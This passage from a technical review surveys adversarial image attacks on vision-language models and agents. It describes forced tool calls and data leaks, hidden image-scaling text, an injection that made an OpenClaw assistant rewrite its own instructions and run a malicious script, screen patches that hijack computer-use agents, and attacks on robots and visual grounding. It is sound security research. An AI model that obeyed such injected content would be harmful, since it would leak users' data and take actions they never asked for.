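| Send a short email | 98 / 92 / 100 | 98 / 92 / 100 | 69 / 61 / 69 | 69 / 58 / 69 |
| Send a longer email | 100 / 100 / 86 | 100 / 68 / 0 | 61 / 48 / 31 | 56 / 31 / 0 |
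| Book a flight | 22 / 0 / 46 | 20 / 0 / 44 | 9 / 0 / 9 | 8 / 0 / 9 |
| Leak the user's words | 34 / 0 / 32 | 2 / 0 / 10 | 23 / 0 / 27 | 6 / 0 / 8 |

According to the paper's abstract, the images make the model follow the tool syntax about 98 per cent of the time. That figure is for the easier calls on the best images. The three email calls average 95 per cent on questions about the picture and 61 per cent on unrelated questions. Across all five goals, the averages are 66 per cent on questions about the picture and 41 per cent on unrelated ones.

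The longer email shows why valid calls and exact calls have to be measured separately. On the third image, the model wrote a valid call for 86 per cent of picture questions but never the exact call the attacker wanted. An image that caused the same small mistake every time would produce these scores. The software would still send those emails. A wrong word in the message might not matter to the attacker, but a wrong character in the link would. A call with broken syntax sends no email and stays visible in the reply as a string of code.

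The gap between picture questions and unrelated ones may come partly from the training, in which Fu, Wang and colleagues mixed the two kinds in a ratio of 85 to 15. They don't say which kind had the larger share, but in *Imprompter*, by several of the same researchers, picture questions did.

A second test used questions unlike those in the training set. GPT-4 wrote 50 questions about each picture from a summary of its content, and 50 general ones. For the two simpler calls, deletion and the short email, two of the images still had exact success rates of 92 to 100 per cent on the picture questions. The third fell from 90 to 62 per cent on deletion and from 92 to 66 per cent on the short email, so the claim that the images transfer "almost equally well" holds for only two of the three.

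The leak succeeded far more often for Bailey and colleagues, who attacked a different model and used many more training inputs. Their target output was also easier to produce, since the model did not have to answer the question first or encode the user's words for a web address.

### Would the user notice?

Fu, Wang and colleagues asked three computer science graduate students to judge whether replies were reasonable and natural, given the question and the clean picture. The students saw 214 replies made under attack and 214 made without it. The researchers removed any valid tool call from the replies, as the software would. By majority vote, the attack reduced approval from 48 to 37 per cent for questions about the picture and from 86 to 77 per cent for unrelated questions.

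The paper describes this as a drop of only about 10 per cent, but it is closer to 10 percentage points. For questions about the picture, the attack reduced the number of acceptable replies by nearly a quarter. The students rejected more than half of the model's normal answers to these questions, which helped the attacker, because a strange reply would stand out more with a better model.

Replies that contained a valid call did better than average, with approval falling from 48 to 45 per cent for picture questions and from 90 to 83 per cent for unrelated ones. Much of the drop in approval for picture questions therefore came from failed attacks, perhaps because fragments of the call remained in the reply. If an attacker spreads such an image widely, the risk of exposure comes mainly from the attacks that fail.

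GPT-4 was much better at finding the attacked replies. It was given four replies to the same question, one of them made under attack, and asked to pick the one that differed most. It picked the attacked reply 83 per cent of the time for questions about the picture and 69 per cent for questions unrelated to it, against 25 per cent by chance. But a user sees only one reply, with nothing to compare it to. For questions about the picture, GPT-4's choices also predicted which replies the students would reject no better than chance, so the two tests measured different things. Many users could take the attacked replies for normal ones, but a monitor that reran the question with a clean copy of the picture could detect them.

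Neither test covers what happens after the reply, when the user may still notice that a hidden tool call has emptied the inbox or left an unfamiliar message in the sent folder.

### Leaking the gist of a conversation

*Imprompter* returned to the Markdown leak, but aimed to make the model put a few important words from the conversation in a web address rather than everything the user had typed. Its image attack dropped the penalty on the perturbation and trained on whole conversations, each followed by a new question.

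On PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter VLM from Google, the six images tested produced a correctly formed request in 82 to 88 per cent of conversations. In those requests, 73 to 86 per cent of the extracted words were correct on average. The earlier attack produced a valid leaking address at most 34 per cent of the time with a faint perturbation, but reached 100 per cent when visible changes were allowed. The new images also had SSIM values well below 0.9 (0.58 to 0.79), and the two attacks were tested on different models, so the comparison does not show that the newer method is better at producing the format.

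Fu, Li and colleagues also found images easier to optimise than text, but they tested the images only on an agent they had built themselves, because no commercial agent that accepted images met their requirements. Their text prompts, made on open models, also leaked words from LeChat, the assistant of the French company Mistral. Mistral has since locked down Markdown images in LeChat, according to the software developer Simon Willison's blog.

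### Image-driven tool calls in newer models

The strongest recent evidence comes from images that contain written instructions, which can be made without gradients. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes images whose text becomes visible only when they are shrunk. Many applications shrink large images before passing them to the model, and each pixel in the smaller version is a weighted mix of several original ones. Trail of Bits, a security company, made the text appear by adjusting the original pixels that most affect the smaller version. The attacker needs to know how the application resizes images, but not the model's weights.

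Trail of Bits tried this on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, connected to tools from the automation service Zapier. The default configuration approved every tool call without asking the user. When a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, the assistant emailed their calendar data to the attacker. Trail of Bits recommends that text in an image never start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. Fu, Wang and colleagues had already called for strict authorisation in 2023.

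Newer models do not obey just any text in a picture. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested six VLMs on 100 scanned documents, each paired with an ordinary user question and a different target tool call. The system prompt told the model to use the tool only if the user's request required it. A trial succeeded only if the model called the right tool with exactly the right arguments in its own call format. Describing the call or writing it as Python code did not count.

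Plain-language instructions written into the image succeeded in 8.7 per cent of trials on average. The researchers' method starts the document with one line of text that dictates the output instead of describing a task. A second language model rewords the line after each failure, using up to 1,600 queries per document. The method produced the exact tool call in 47 per cent of trials on both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 85 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 85 to 100 per cent on three open-weight models.

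The same study tried images optimised with gradients on other models. Two such methods never produced the exact call on any of the six models tested, and a third did so at most 10 per cent of the time. These results measure only transfer between models. Chen and colleagues do not report how well the images worked on the models used to make them, so the study does not show whether an attacker with a current model's weights could force an exact call.

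An attacker can hide the purpose of a gradient-based image, but usually not that of a line of readable text. When the text almost blended into the page, the attack's success rate fell to zero on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but stayed at 77 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

One tool call can also have effects that outlast the conversation. Chen and colleagues simulated OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, in a public Discord channel where the attacker could post both a message and a picture. The attacker wanted tool calls that would overwrite files the assistant loads into its system prompt at every start, adding a sentence that permitted something previously forbidden. Even after 1,600 steps of optimisation, messages alone succeeded in none of the trials on GPT-5.5 and 32 per cent of those on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A simpler message with an optimised image succeeded in 90 and 100 per cent, respectively.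 The group then sent one such message and image to a real OpenClaw assistant, which rewrote its own instructions and, after a follow-up request, downloaded and ran a malicious script.

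## What changes when the model operates a computer from screenshots?

A computer-use agent is a program that lets a VLM operate a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It can open any program and visit any website that its user can, whereas an assistant with only an email tool can misuse only that tool. It also processes whatever is on the screen, including pictures that strangers have posted, so an attacker doesn't need the user to upload anything. However, the attacker's picture passes through several pieces of software before it reaches the model, and each can weaken the perturbation.

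### From screenshot to click

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with three main parts: a screen parser, a VLM and an action interface. The agent first takes a screenshot. The parser, a separate program, finds the buttons, icons and pieces of text in it and draws a numbered box around each. It also lists each element's number, type, description and position.

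The VLM receives the marked screenshot, usually shrunk to fit its input, and a long text. This text contains the user's request, general instructions from the developer, notes on the agent's earlier steps and the parser's list. For one social media page with 62 elements, the text was about 5,200 tokens long. The VLM then writes some reasoning, a plan and its next commands. The action interface extracts the commands, which must follow a fixed format, and turns them into mouse clicks and key presses. The agent then takes a new screenshot and repeats the cycle. Some agents have no parser, and their VLM writes the coordinates of each click itself.

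### What lies between the attacker and the model

Someone who posts a picture on a website controls only the pixels of that picture. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the region of the screen that it covers, the attacker has to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(r(s_b + \delta),\, c,\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \text{ and } \delta = 0 \text{ outside } \mathcal{R}$$

Here $s_b$ is the screenshot with the parser's boxes drawn on it, $r$ is the resizing, $c$ is all the text the VLM receives, and $y$ is the list of commands the attacker wants.

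The attacker can't compute a gradient through the parser because it makes yes-or-no decisions about where to draw boxes. Aichberger and colleagues ran the parser once on the clean screenshot and treated its boxes and list as fixed. This works only if the perturbation leaves the parser's output unchanged, so they chose regions that contained no boxes and periodically checked that the perturbation had not created one. If it had, the program would have returned to an earlier version of the patch, but this never happened.

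Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so shrinking a screenshot can erase a fine pattern. The usual resizing software also provides no gradients, so attackers replace it with a differentiable version during optimisation. This steers the search towards patterns that survive resizing.

*EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) identified a further step that earlier attacks on screenshots had left out, which is the computer's adjustment of a web page's colours to suit its monitor. The screenshot records the adjusted colours, so the same page gives different pixel values on different types of monitor. Perturbations that ignored this adjustment failed entirely when the researchers built them into a page. The researchers instead trained a small neural network for each type of monitor to imitate the adjustment, and computed gradients through that network. On an agent that used Google's Gemma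 3, the attack's success rate was 91 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method. However, the attack assumes an unusually powerful attacker, who controls the page's source code and can alter most of the screen.

Aichberger and colleagues optimised their patches directly on screenshots, without a colour step, so their results may overstate how well a posted picture would work on an unfamiliar monitor or on a site that compresses uploads.

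The attacker also can't control when the agent sees the picture. The agent may open a browser, type an address and scroll before the picture appears. By then the text input contains notes on those steps, which the attacker could not have known when making the picture.

### Malicious image patches

A malicious image patch is a region of the screen perturbed to make an agent write the attacker's commands. Aichberger and colleagues tested such patches in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment with 154 everyday tasks in 12 categories. The agent used the instruction-tuned, 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision as its VLM and OmniParser as its parser.

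The patch was the middle of the background image in the desktop setting and a picture in the first post of a feed in the social media setting. The researchers said it covered about a seventh of the screen in both cases, though by their pixel counts the social media patch covered closer to 12 per cent. The perturbation was limited to 25/255, but on the desktop they faded it towards the edges of the patch, which reduced the average limit to about 3/255.

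One target output, 33 tokens long, runs a command that disrupts the computer, and the other, 52 tokens long, opens a website the user did not ask for. An output counted as a success only if it matched the target exactly. The researchers used 12 user requests and 12 screens per setting to train the patches and kept another 12 of each for testing. The test screens had icons in different places or different posts further down the feed.

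They first fitted each patch to one request and one screen. The patches always worked on that pair and often worked with new requests, but they never worked on a new screen, even when the patch was in the same place. A new request changes only a few words among thousands, whereas a new screen changes the rest of the picture and the parser's list.

The researchers then trained each patch on all 144 combinations of request and screen, eight at a time. Training took 20,000 steps for the desktop and 28,000 for social media, compared with at most 600 and 3,000 for a single combination. The table gives success rates as percentages. The first number in each cell is for greedy decoding, where the model always chooses the most likely token. The second is for a temperature of 1, where it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

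| Setting and target | One training pair: new requests, same screen | 144 training pairs: new requests and screens | 144 pairs: new parser as well | 144 pairs: later steps, new screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, disruption | 91 / 66 | 100 / 89 | 59 / 36 | – |
| Desktop, website | 78 / 33 | 100 / 90 | 40 / 24 | – |
| Social media, disruption | 57 / 31 | 100 / 75 | 62 / 29 | 67 / 45 |
| Social media, website | 100 / 46 | 100 / 84 | 98 / 71 | 42 / 38 |

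### What the stopping rule guarantees

The optimisation stopped once every token of the target had a probability above 99 per cent. Greedy decoding then always produces the target. With random sampling, the probabilities of the 33-token and 52-token strings are at least

$$0.99^{33} \approx 0.72 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.99^{52} \approx 0.59$$

An attacker who stops exactly at the threshold can therefore expect the model to produce the shorter target 72 per cent of the time and the longer one 59 per cent.

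The patches did better than this, succeeding 90 to 93 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 on the requests and screens used in training. The longer target did no worse than the shorter one. A rate of 93 per cent over 52 tokens implies an average probability of about 99.86 per cent per token, so most tokens must have been well past the threshold. The guarantee covers only the eight pairs in the batch that ended the optimisation, and does not extend to new screens, where the lowest success rate was 75 per cent.

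### A new parser, later steps and a new model

Aichberger and colleagues tested the patches on a different parser by replacing OmniParser with a combination of two older programs, which found different elements and described them differently. With greedy decoding, the social media patch for the website target still worked 98 per cent of the time, but the success rates of the other three patches fell by between 38 and 60 percentage points. The researchers call this successful transfer, which is fair in that the patches were not trained on the second parser. They expect that training on several parsers would help.

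To test the patch at later steps, the researchers started the agent from an empty desktop and asked it to summarise the latest posts on a social media site. The agent took between one and ten steps to reach the site. The researchers then showed it the prepared screens containing the patch, along with the notes it had made along the way. On new screens, greedy decoding produced the targets 67 and 42 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent when the patch appeared at the agent's first step. The test used only one request. At a temperature of 1, the agent reached the site in just one of five attempts, so the rates for that temperature probably depend on a single history.

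The attack failed when the agent used a VLM that the patch had not been trained on. The group trained one desktop patch on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision at once, which took about 74,000 steps. It worked on all three at least 91 per cent of the time, even at a temperature of 1. It never worked on a fourth version, the 90-billion-parameter model before instruction training, although the instruction-trained version of that model was one of the three. The attacker therefore has to guess which model an agent runs, but one patch can cover several guesses.

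Aichberger and colleagues argue that attacks with low success rates could still do great harm. If agents had hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers. They also suggest that a patch could spread like a computer worm by making agents share the post that contains it, but they did not test this.

### From the right words to a real effect

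An exact match shows that the model wrote the attacker's commands, but they may still fail when the agent runs them. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the attack at three stages: whether the model wrote the target text, whether the agent's software recognised it as the intended action, and whether files, settings or services on the computer changed.

The researchers attacked five open models. The two Qwen models shared one agent program, and the other three each had their own. For each model, the researchers combined 15 attacker goals, such as copying private files or stopping a service, with two web pages and four innocent tasks, which gave 120 cases. The patches measured 700 by 500 pixels and had a perturbation budget of about 32/255. The researchers trained each patch on the same model that would later see it, then published the patch on a web page they controlled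 for the agent to visit.

| Model | Target text | Recognised action | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS produced the target text every time, but nothing on the computer changed. It often clicked in the wrong place or repeated the same action. EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page without acting. In some successful attacks, the agent ran the attacker's command and then returned to the user's task, so the user might not have noticed the attack.

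Liu and colleagues attribute the first drop, from 84.5 to 47.0 per cent, largely to outputs in a format that the agent's software could not use. But the target-text figures appear to come from saved screenshots, so part of the drop may have come from the patch working less well when a real browser displayed it. The choice of tasks probably helped the attacker, because all four innocent tasks required the agent to open a terminal (the window for typing commands), which the attack also needed.

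The patches were highly sensitive to position. A patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 tests at its original place on the page, but in none of 96 tests at eight nearby positions. Aichberger and colleagues also kept the patch in one place, so their high success rates on new screens do not show that a patch would still work after scrolling.

Training can deal with some of this movement. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, studied agents that choose an item on a page by writing its label. If a shop reorders its listings and the attacker's carpet moves from label 3 to label 7, a picture trained to make the model write "click 3" would send the customer to another seller's product. Han and colleagues therefore rebuilt the page at every training step, placing the attacker's picture in a different position among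 different products, and changed the target to match the new label. The picture had to make the model choose the attacker's item wherever it appeared.

They also shortened the target. An agent's software discards most of what the model writes and keeps only the command, so they traced the program code to find which parts of the output could affect the click, and computed the loss on those tokens alone. This cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the average success rate from 70 to 92 per cent.

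The tests covered 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test site, with six VLMs and a budget of 16/255. An attack succeeded if the browser clicked the attacker's item, and Han and colleagues included only tasks in which the agent would otherwise have chosen something else. The 92 per cent figure is for page layouts used in training. On public sites with new layouts, success rates were 2 to 8 points lower. Rates were lowest, at 61 to 75 per cent, for home services, where the pictures were often small. With one of the two agent programs tested on public sites, the agent clicked the attacker's item 90 per cent of the time and completed the purchase or booking 87 per cent of the time.

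This is far above the 20 per cent in *AgentHijack*, but the task was much easier. The agent was already about to click one of several similar items, and the attack only had to change which one. The agents in *AgentHijack* had to open a terminal and type an exact command unrelated to the user's request.

### Do some model families resist better?

*Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, 2026) compared two open models as shopping agents in an imitation online shop. The agent received a request such as "buy a sweater", looked at screenshots of the shop and clicked until it had bought something or run out of turns. One product picture had a perturbation of up to 16/255, meant to make the agent buy that product by mistake.

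Two of the three attacks, PGD with a random starting point and the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), used gradients through the VLM itself. BIM is the same procedure as PGD but starts from the clean picture. The third attack used four public CLIP encoders instead of the VLM, and pushed the picture's embedding away from the original in all four at once. Each condition had 630 trials, and the table gives the share in which the agent bought the right product.

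| Condition | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| BIM | 47.4% | 93.5% |
| PGD | 46.2% | 92.3% |
| CLIP encoders | 33.1% | 84.5% |

Paredes La Torre reports attack success rates of 53 to 67 per cent on LLaVA and 7 to 16 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL, counting an attack as successful when the agent buys the attacker's product. But the reported rates equal 100 minus the percentage of correct purchases, so they include mistakes that the agents would have made anyway, and they may include trials in which the agent bought a third product or nothing. The attacks lowered the share of correct purchases from its level on clean pictures by 43 to 57 percentage points for LLaVA and 5 to 14 for Qwen2.5-VL.

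The gap between the models is large. Paredes La Torre attributes it to their architectures but warns that two families are too few to generalise from. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of architecture, because the models also differ in their training. The attack through CLIP also had an advantage against LLaVA-1.5, because that model uses one of the four encoders.

The low rates for BIM and PGD on Qwen2.5-VL may also reflect a weak search. The update rule in the main text, taken literally, makes the correct answer more likely, although an appendix gives the attacker's target instead. Other researchers have made Qwen2.5-VL output exact sentences with the same budget. In the shopping and booking tests by Han and colleagues, attacks succeeded slightly more often on the older Qwen2-VL (92.5 per cent) than on LLaVA-1.5 (88.4 per cent). The BIM and PGD results are therefore weak evidence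 that Qwen models are robust, though they do support testing each model before deploying it, as Paredes La Torre recommends.

### Robots

Some robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn a camera picture and an instruction into movements. OpenVLA, an open model of this kind, describes each robot arm movement with seven values: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It divides the range of each position and rotation value into 256 steps and predicts a step as it would a token, so an attacker with the weights can compute gradients in the usual way.

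A wrong token matters less here than in a command, because neighbouring steps are almost the same movement. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, therefore used a loss that takes the size of the error into account:

$$L = \sum_{i} \Big( \sum_{b} p_i(b)\, v_b - y_i^{\text{far}} \Big)^2$$

For each value $i$ under attack, $p_i(b)$ is the probability of step $b$, and $v_b$ is that step's place in the range. The inner sum is the average movement the model predicts. The loss pulls this average towards $y_i^{\text{far}}$, the end of the range furthest from the correct movement.

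OpenVLA failed every task in simulation when a small patch was in the camera's view. It failed 23.5 per cent of tasks without a patch and 28.3 per cent with random noise. Using an ordinary untargeted loss caused almost as many failures (99.8 per cent), but the robot's movements strayed less. On a real arm, the robot failed in just over 43 per cent of 100 trials with the patch, and some of those failures might have happened anyway. Making a robot fail takes less control than making an agent type a command, because almost any large error is enough.

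*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) provides better evidence of control. When the experimenters held a printed patch in the camera's view, a real robot arm moved to the attacker's chosen position and stayed there. It resumed its task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they brought it back.

The attacker may not need the robot's own model. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) optimised patches only on the VLM from which OpenVLA was developed, and they cut OpenVLA's average success rate in simulation to about 35 per cent. The other two studies report a rate of about 76 per cent without an attack.

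## How can an image make a model point to the wrong object?

Visual grounding is the task of locating the object that a text describes, such as "the woman in the red coat". Computer-use agents rely on it to turn "add this to my basket" into a click in the right place. Because many VLMs write the coordinates of a box or a point as ordinary text, the attacks on other kinds of answer also apply to grounding. But numbers differ from words in that one wrong digit may move a box to the other side of the picture or leave it almost where it was.

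The VLM in *MiniGPT-v2* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a box with four whole numbers from 0 to 100. These give the left, top, right and bottom edges as percentages of the picture's width or height. For example, 20, 30, 60 and 70 describe a box that runs from 20% to 60% of the way across the picture and from 30% to 70% of the way down. The model processes pictures at 448 by 448 pixels, so each unit is about 4.5 pixels.

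### When does a box count as correct?

A model's box rarely coincides exactly with the one a human annotator drew, so researchers measure how far the two overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that both boxes cover, divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose both boxes are 40 by 40 pixels and the model's box is 10 pixels too far to the right. They share 30 × 40 = 1,200 square pixels and together cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU is 800 / 2,400, or 0.33. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the model's answer counts as correct in the first case and wrong in the second.

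A box of the right size can slide sideways by up to a third of its width before it fails this test. An attack that shifts each coordinate by only a unit or two therefore achieves nothing unless the object is very small.

### Four objectives, one model

*Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of attacks on grounding. It tested two ways to make MiniGPT-v2 miss an object and two ways to make it point to a location the attacker chose instead.

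The embedding attack ignores the question. It pushes the output of the vision encoder $E$ as far as possible from its output for the clean picture:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \|E(x+\delta) - E(x)\|_2^2$$

The box-text attack works on the answer. Given the description $q_i$ of an object, it lowers the probability of the text of the correct box, $b_i$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \log p(b_i \mid x+\delta,\, q_i)$$

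In the single-box attack, the model should give the same box $b_u$ whatever object the user asks for:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \log p(b_u \mid x+\delta,\, q_i)$$

The exchange attack gives each object the box of the next one in the list, and the last object the box of the first:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \log p(b_{i+1} \mid x+\delta,\, q_i)$$

In a picture of a dog, a ball and a bench, the model would point to the ball when asked for the dog, the bench when asked for the ball, and the dog when asked for the bench.

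Gao and colleagues ran each attack for 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 16/255. They tested the 7-billion-parameter MiniGPT-v2 on RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, three collections of photographs with described objects. The single-box attack targeted the top left corner, covering 4 per cent of the picture. The table gives averages over the eight test splits, where a match means an IoU above 0.5.

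| Attack | What the percentage counts | Clean picture | Attacked picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Boxes on the right object | 81% | 23% |
| Box text | Boxes on the right object | 81% | 39% |
| Single box | Boxes on the chosen corner | 0.1% | 62% |
| Exchange | Boxes on the next object | 9% | 30% |

The paper's prose gives 33.90 per cent for the box-text attack, but the eight values in its table average 38.90 per cent, so 33.90 is probably a misprint.

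Gao and colleagues suggest that the embedding attack did more damage because it disrupts the image's features directly, while the box-text attack mainly affects how the model writes its answer. Another explanation is that the box-text attack's loss penalises the exact digits of the correct box, and the model can avoid those digits by writing 35 instead of 34, which hardly moves the box. Later work on screenshots, described below, supports the second explanation.

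They say the exchange is difficult because its targets are usually smaller than the corner and change from object to object. That seems reasonable, since the single-box attack only has to produce one short string. The exchange scored 30 per cent, but clean pictures already scored 9 per cent, presumably because neighbouring boxes overlap or the model sometimes picks the wrong object. The attack therefore added about 21 percentage points.

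It is also unclear whether the objects swapped places. The published formulas use one description at a time and do not sum the loss over all the objects in an image. If the program made a separate perturbation for each description, no single image had to misdirect every request, and swapping the objects would be harder in practice than the figures suggest.

The study shows that a perturbation can control the location a VLM gives, but it covers one model from 2023, one box format and one fairly large budget. Tests with smaller budgets on other grounding systems have had mixed results. *VEAttack* (2025) reports that an encoder attack with a budget of 2/255 cut the accuracy of ReCLIP, a system built on CLIP, from 48 to 27 per cent on one RefCOCO split. In *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025), by Tian, Lin and colleagues, targeted attacks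 on ALBEF, a 2021 model, succeeded only 4 to 12 per cent of the time at 2/255 and 4/255. Neither system writes its boxes as text, so these results are weak evidence about attacks on models that write coordinates as digits.

### From photographs to buttons

Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, applied the embedding attack and the single-box attack to models that locate buttons, icons and text on a screen. They kept the budget of 16/255 and the 100 steps. A click counts as correct if it lands anywhere inside the right element, so IoU is not used. The target region was again the top left corner, but it covered only 0.04 per cent of the screen, a hundredth of the share Gao and colleagues used.

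The group tested the models on ScreenSpot-v2, a set of tasks on phone, desktop and web screens. They used two resolutions, a high one and a lower one of about 200,000 pixels per screenshot. SeeClick works only at the lower resolution.

| Model and resolution | Correct clicks, clean | Share of correct clicks lost | Clicks sent to the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, high | 82% | 59% | 0.4% |
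| UGround, high | 87% | 41% | 10% |
| SeeClick, low | 52% | 73% | 76% |
| OS-Atlas, low | 45% | 63% | 4% |
| UGround, low | 70% | 71% | 23% |

The third column gives the relative loss under the embedding attack. OS-Atlas lost 59 per cent of its correct clicks at high resolution, leaving about 34 per cent of all clicks correct. By the same measure, MiniGPT-v2 lost 71 per cent of its correct boxes, a loss similar to that of the screen models at low resolution. Ordinary disturbances such as blur and colour changes caused drops of at most about 5 per cent.

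Both attacks worked better at low resolution, even though the attacker has fewer pixels to change. This may be because small icons are already hard to make out at that resolution, so a weaker disturbance can confuse the model.

The success rates for the corner range from 0.4 to 76 per cent. They are lower on OS-Atlas and UGround, which use Qwen2-VL as their base, than on SeeClick, which uses the older Qwen-VL. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rate for OS-Atlas was low partly because it outputs a whole box, which is harder to control than a point. But a different loss later raised the success rates on both of the newer models considerably, so the low rates may not reflect greater robustness.

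### Why the position of a digit matters

OS-Atlas and UGround write coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000, with one token per digit. Changing the first digit of 950 by one moves the click 100 units, while changing the last digit by one moves it one unit. The ordinary loss on a target text treats both changes alike. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) introduces two losses that account for each digit's position.

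For an untargeted attack, they use the model's digit probabilities to compute an average coordinate:

$$\tilde{c} = \sum_{j} a_j \sum_{v=0}^{9} v\, p_j(v)$$

Here $p_j(v)$ is the probability that digit $j$ is $v$, and $a_j$ is the digit's place value (100, 10 or 1). The attack pushes the average click position as far as possible from the centre of the correct element. Its loss resembles the one on the robot arm's average movement in the OpenVLA attack.

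An average works badly when the attacker wants one particular place. Ran and Zhao give the example of a digit that is 1 with probability 0.48, 8 with probability 0.16 and 9 with probability 0.36. Its average is 5, but a model that always writes the most likely digit will write 1. Their targeted attack therefore raises the probability of each target digit $d_j$ directly, weighted by its place:

$$L = -\frac{\sum_j a_j \log p_j(d_j)}{\sum_j a_j}$$

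In a three-digit coordinate, the hundreds digit gets about 90 per cent of the weight.

The tests of both losses used ScreenSpot-v2, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 100 attack steps, and included only tasks that the model solved on the clean screenshot. The attack's target was another element on the same screen, chosen at random. In one example, the altered screenshot made UGround click the checkout button instead of the quantity box. The table compares success rates for different losses.

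| What the attack optimises | Untargeted, OS-Atlas | Untargeted, UGround | Targeted, OS-Atlas | Targeted, UGround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | 58% | 42% | – | – |
| Every token of the answer | 38% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Digits only, equal weights | 44% | 27% | 35% | 51% |
| Digits only, weighted by place | 63% | 54% | 45% | 63% |
| Distance of the average click | 75% | 73% | 16% | 28% |

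The first two rows show the same pattern as MiniGPT-v2, where the embedding attack beat the attack on the answer's text. In the last row, an output attack whose loss measures how far the click moves does more damage than the embedding attack. The box-text attack was therefore probably weak because of its loss, not because the encoder is a better place to attack.

In *MissClick*'s targeted attacks, computing the loss only on the coordinate digits helped more than weighting those digits by place value. Compared with a loss over every token, the digit-only loss raised success by 22 percentage points on OS-Atlas and 35 on UGround. Weighting by place value added another 10 and 12 points. The loss over every token also covers brackets, commas and, for OS-Atlas, a repetition of the instruction, none of which determines where the click lands.

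The weighted loss improves accuracy on the first digit but loses some on the last. On UGround, the hundreds digits in the model's answers matched the target 77 per cent of the time, up from 63 per cent with equal weights. A wrong last digit moves the click by less than 1 per cent of the screen's width or height, so the click often stays inside the same button.

Many of the failed attacks looked close to success during optimisation. In failed targeted attacks on OS-Atlas, the average click was typically within 2 per cent of a screen width of the target while the program supplied the target text (teacher forcing). When the model wrote its own answer, the click typically landed about half a screen away. Teacher forcing can therefore hide an early wrong digit that ruins the answer the model writes itself.

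With a smaller budget of 4/255, Ran and Zhao still made the models miss the right element in about 54 per cent of tasks. OS-Atlas hit the attacker's chosen element in 25 per cent of tasks, and UGround did so in 35 per cent. The effects were much weaker when they tried the images on the other model or compressed them as JPEG files.

### Misplaced clicks without gradients

Visible icons, as well as faint noise, can misdirect a click. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) pasted harmless icons onto screenshots without covering the right element. A language model proposed which icons to add and where, over five rounds of three attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the right element in at least one attempt on about 22 per cent of screenshots, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so on about 32 per cent. Random icons caused misses on roughly 3 and 8 per cent, respectively. A user can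 see the icons but may have no reason to find them suspicious.

An attacker can also make a model point to the wrong object by tampering with its training. *IAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained VLMs to locate whichever object a hidden pattern in the picture specified.

Some models also misplace clicks without an attacker. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) found in *GUI-Perturbed* that three 7-billion-parameter models lost 27 to 56 percentage points of accuracy when an instruction required spatial reasoning instead of naming the element. Setting the browser's zoom to 70 per cent also reduced accuracy.

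### Hiding a person from newer models

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested five small VLMs that might run on cameras, robots or vehicles, along with six conventional object detectors. They tried to make each model lose track of a person wearing a patterned patch. For each model, they trained one square patch on 1,324 photographs that each showed one person, with random rotations and changes of brightness. The patch was centred on the person, and its sides were half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box.

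Any patch hides part of the body, so the group first pasted a plain grey square in the same place. They counted a failure only if the model found the person with the grey square but not with the trained patch, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The table shows how the VLMs failed on 331 new photographs.

| Model | All failures | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0% | 1.0% |
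| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2% | 53.4% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% | 0% | 1.5% | 18.7% |
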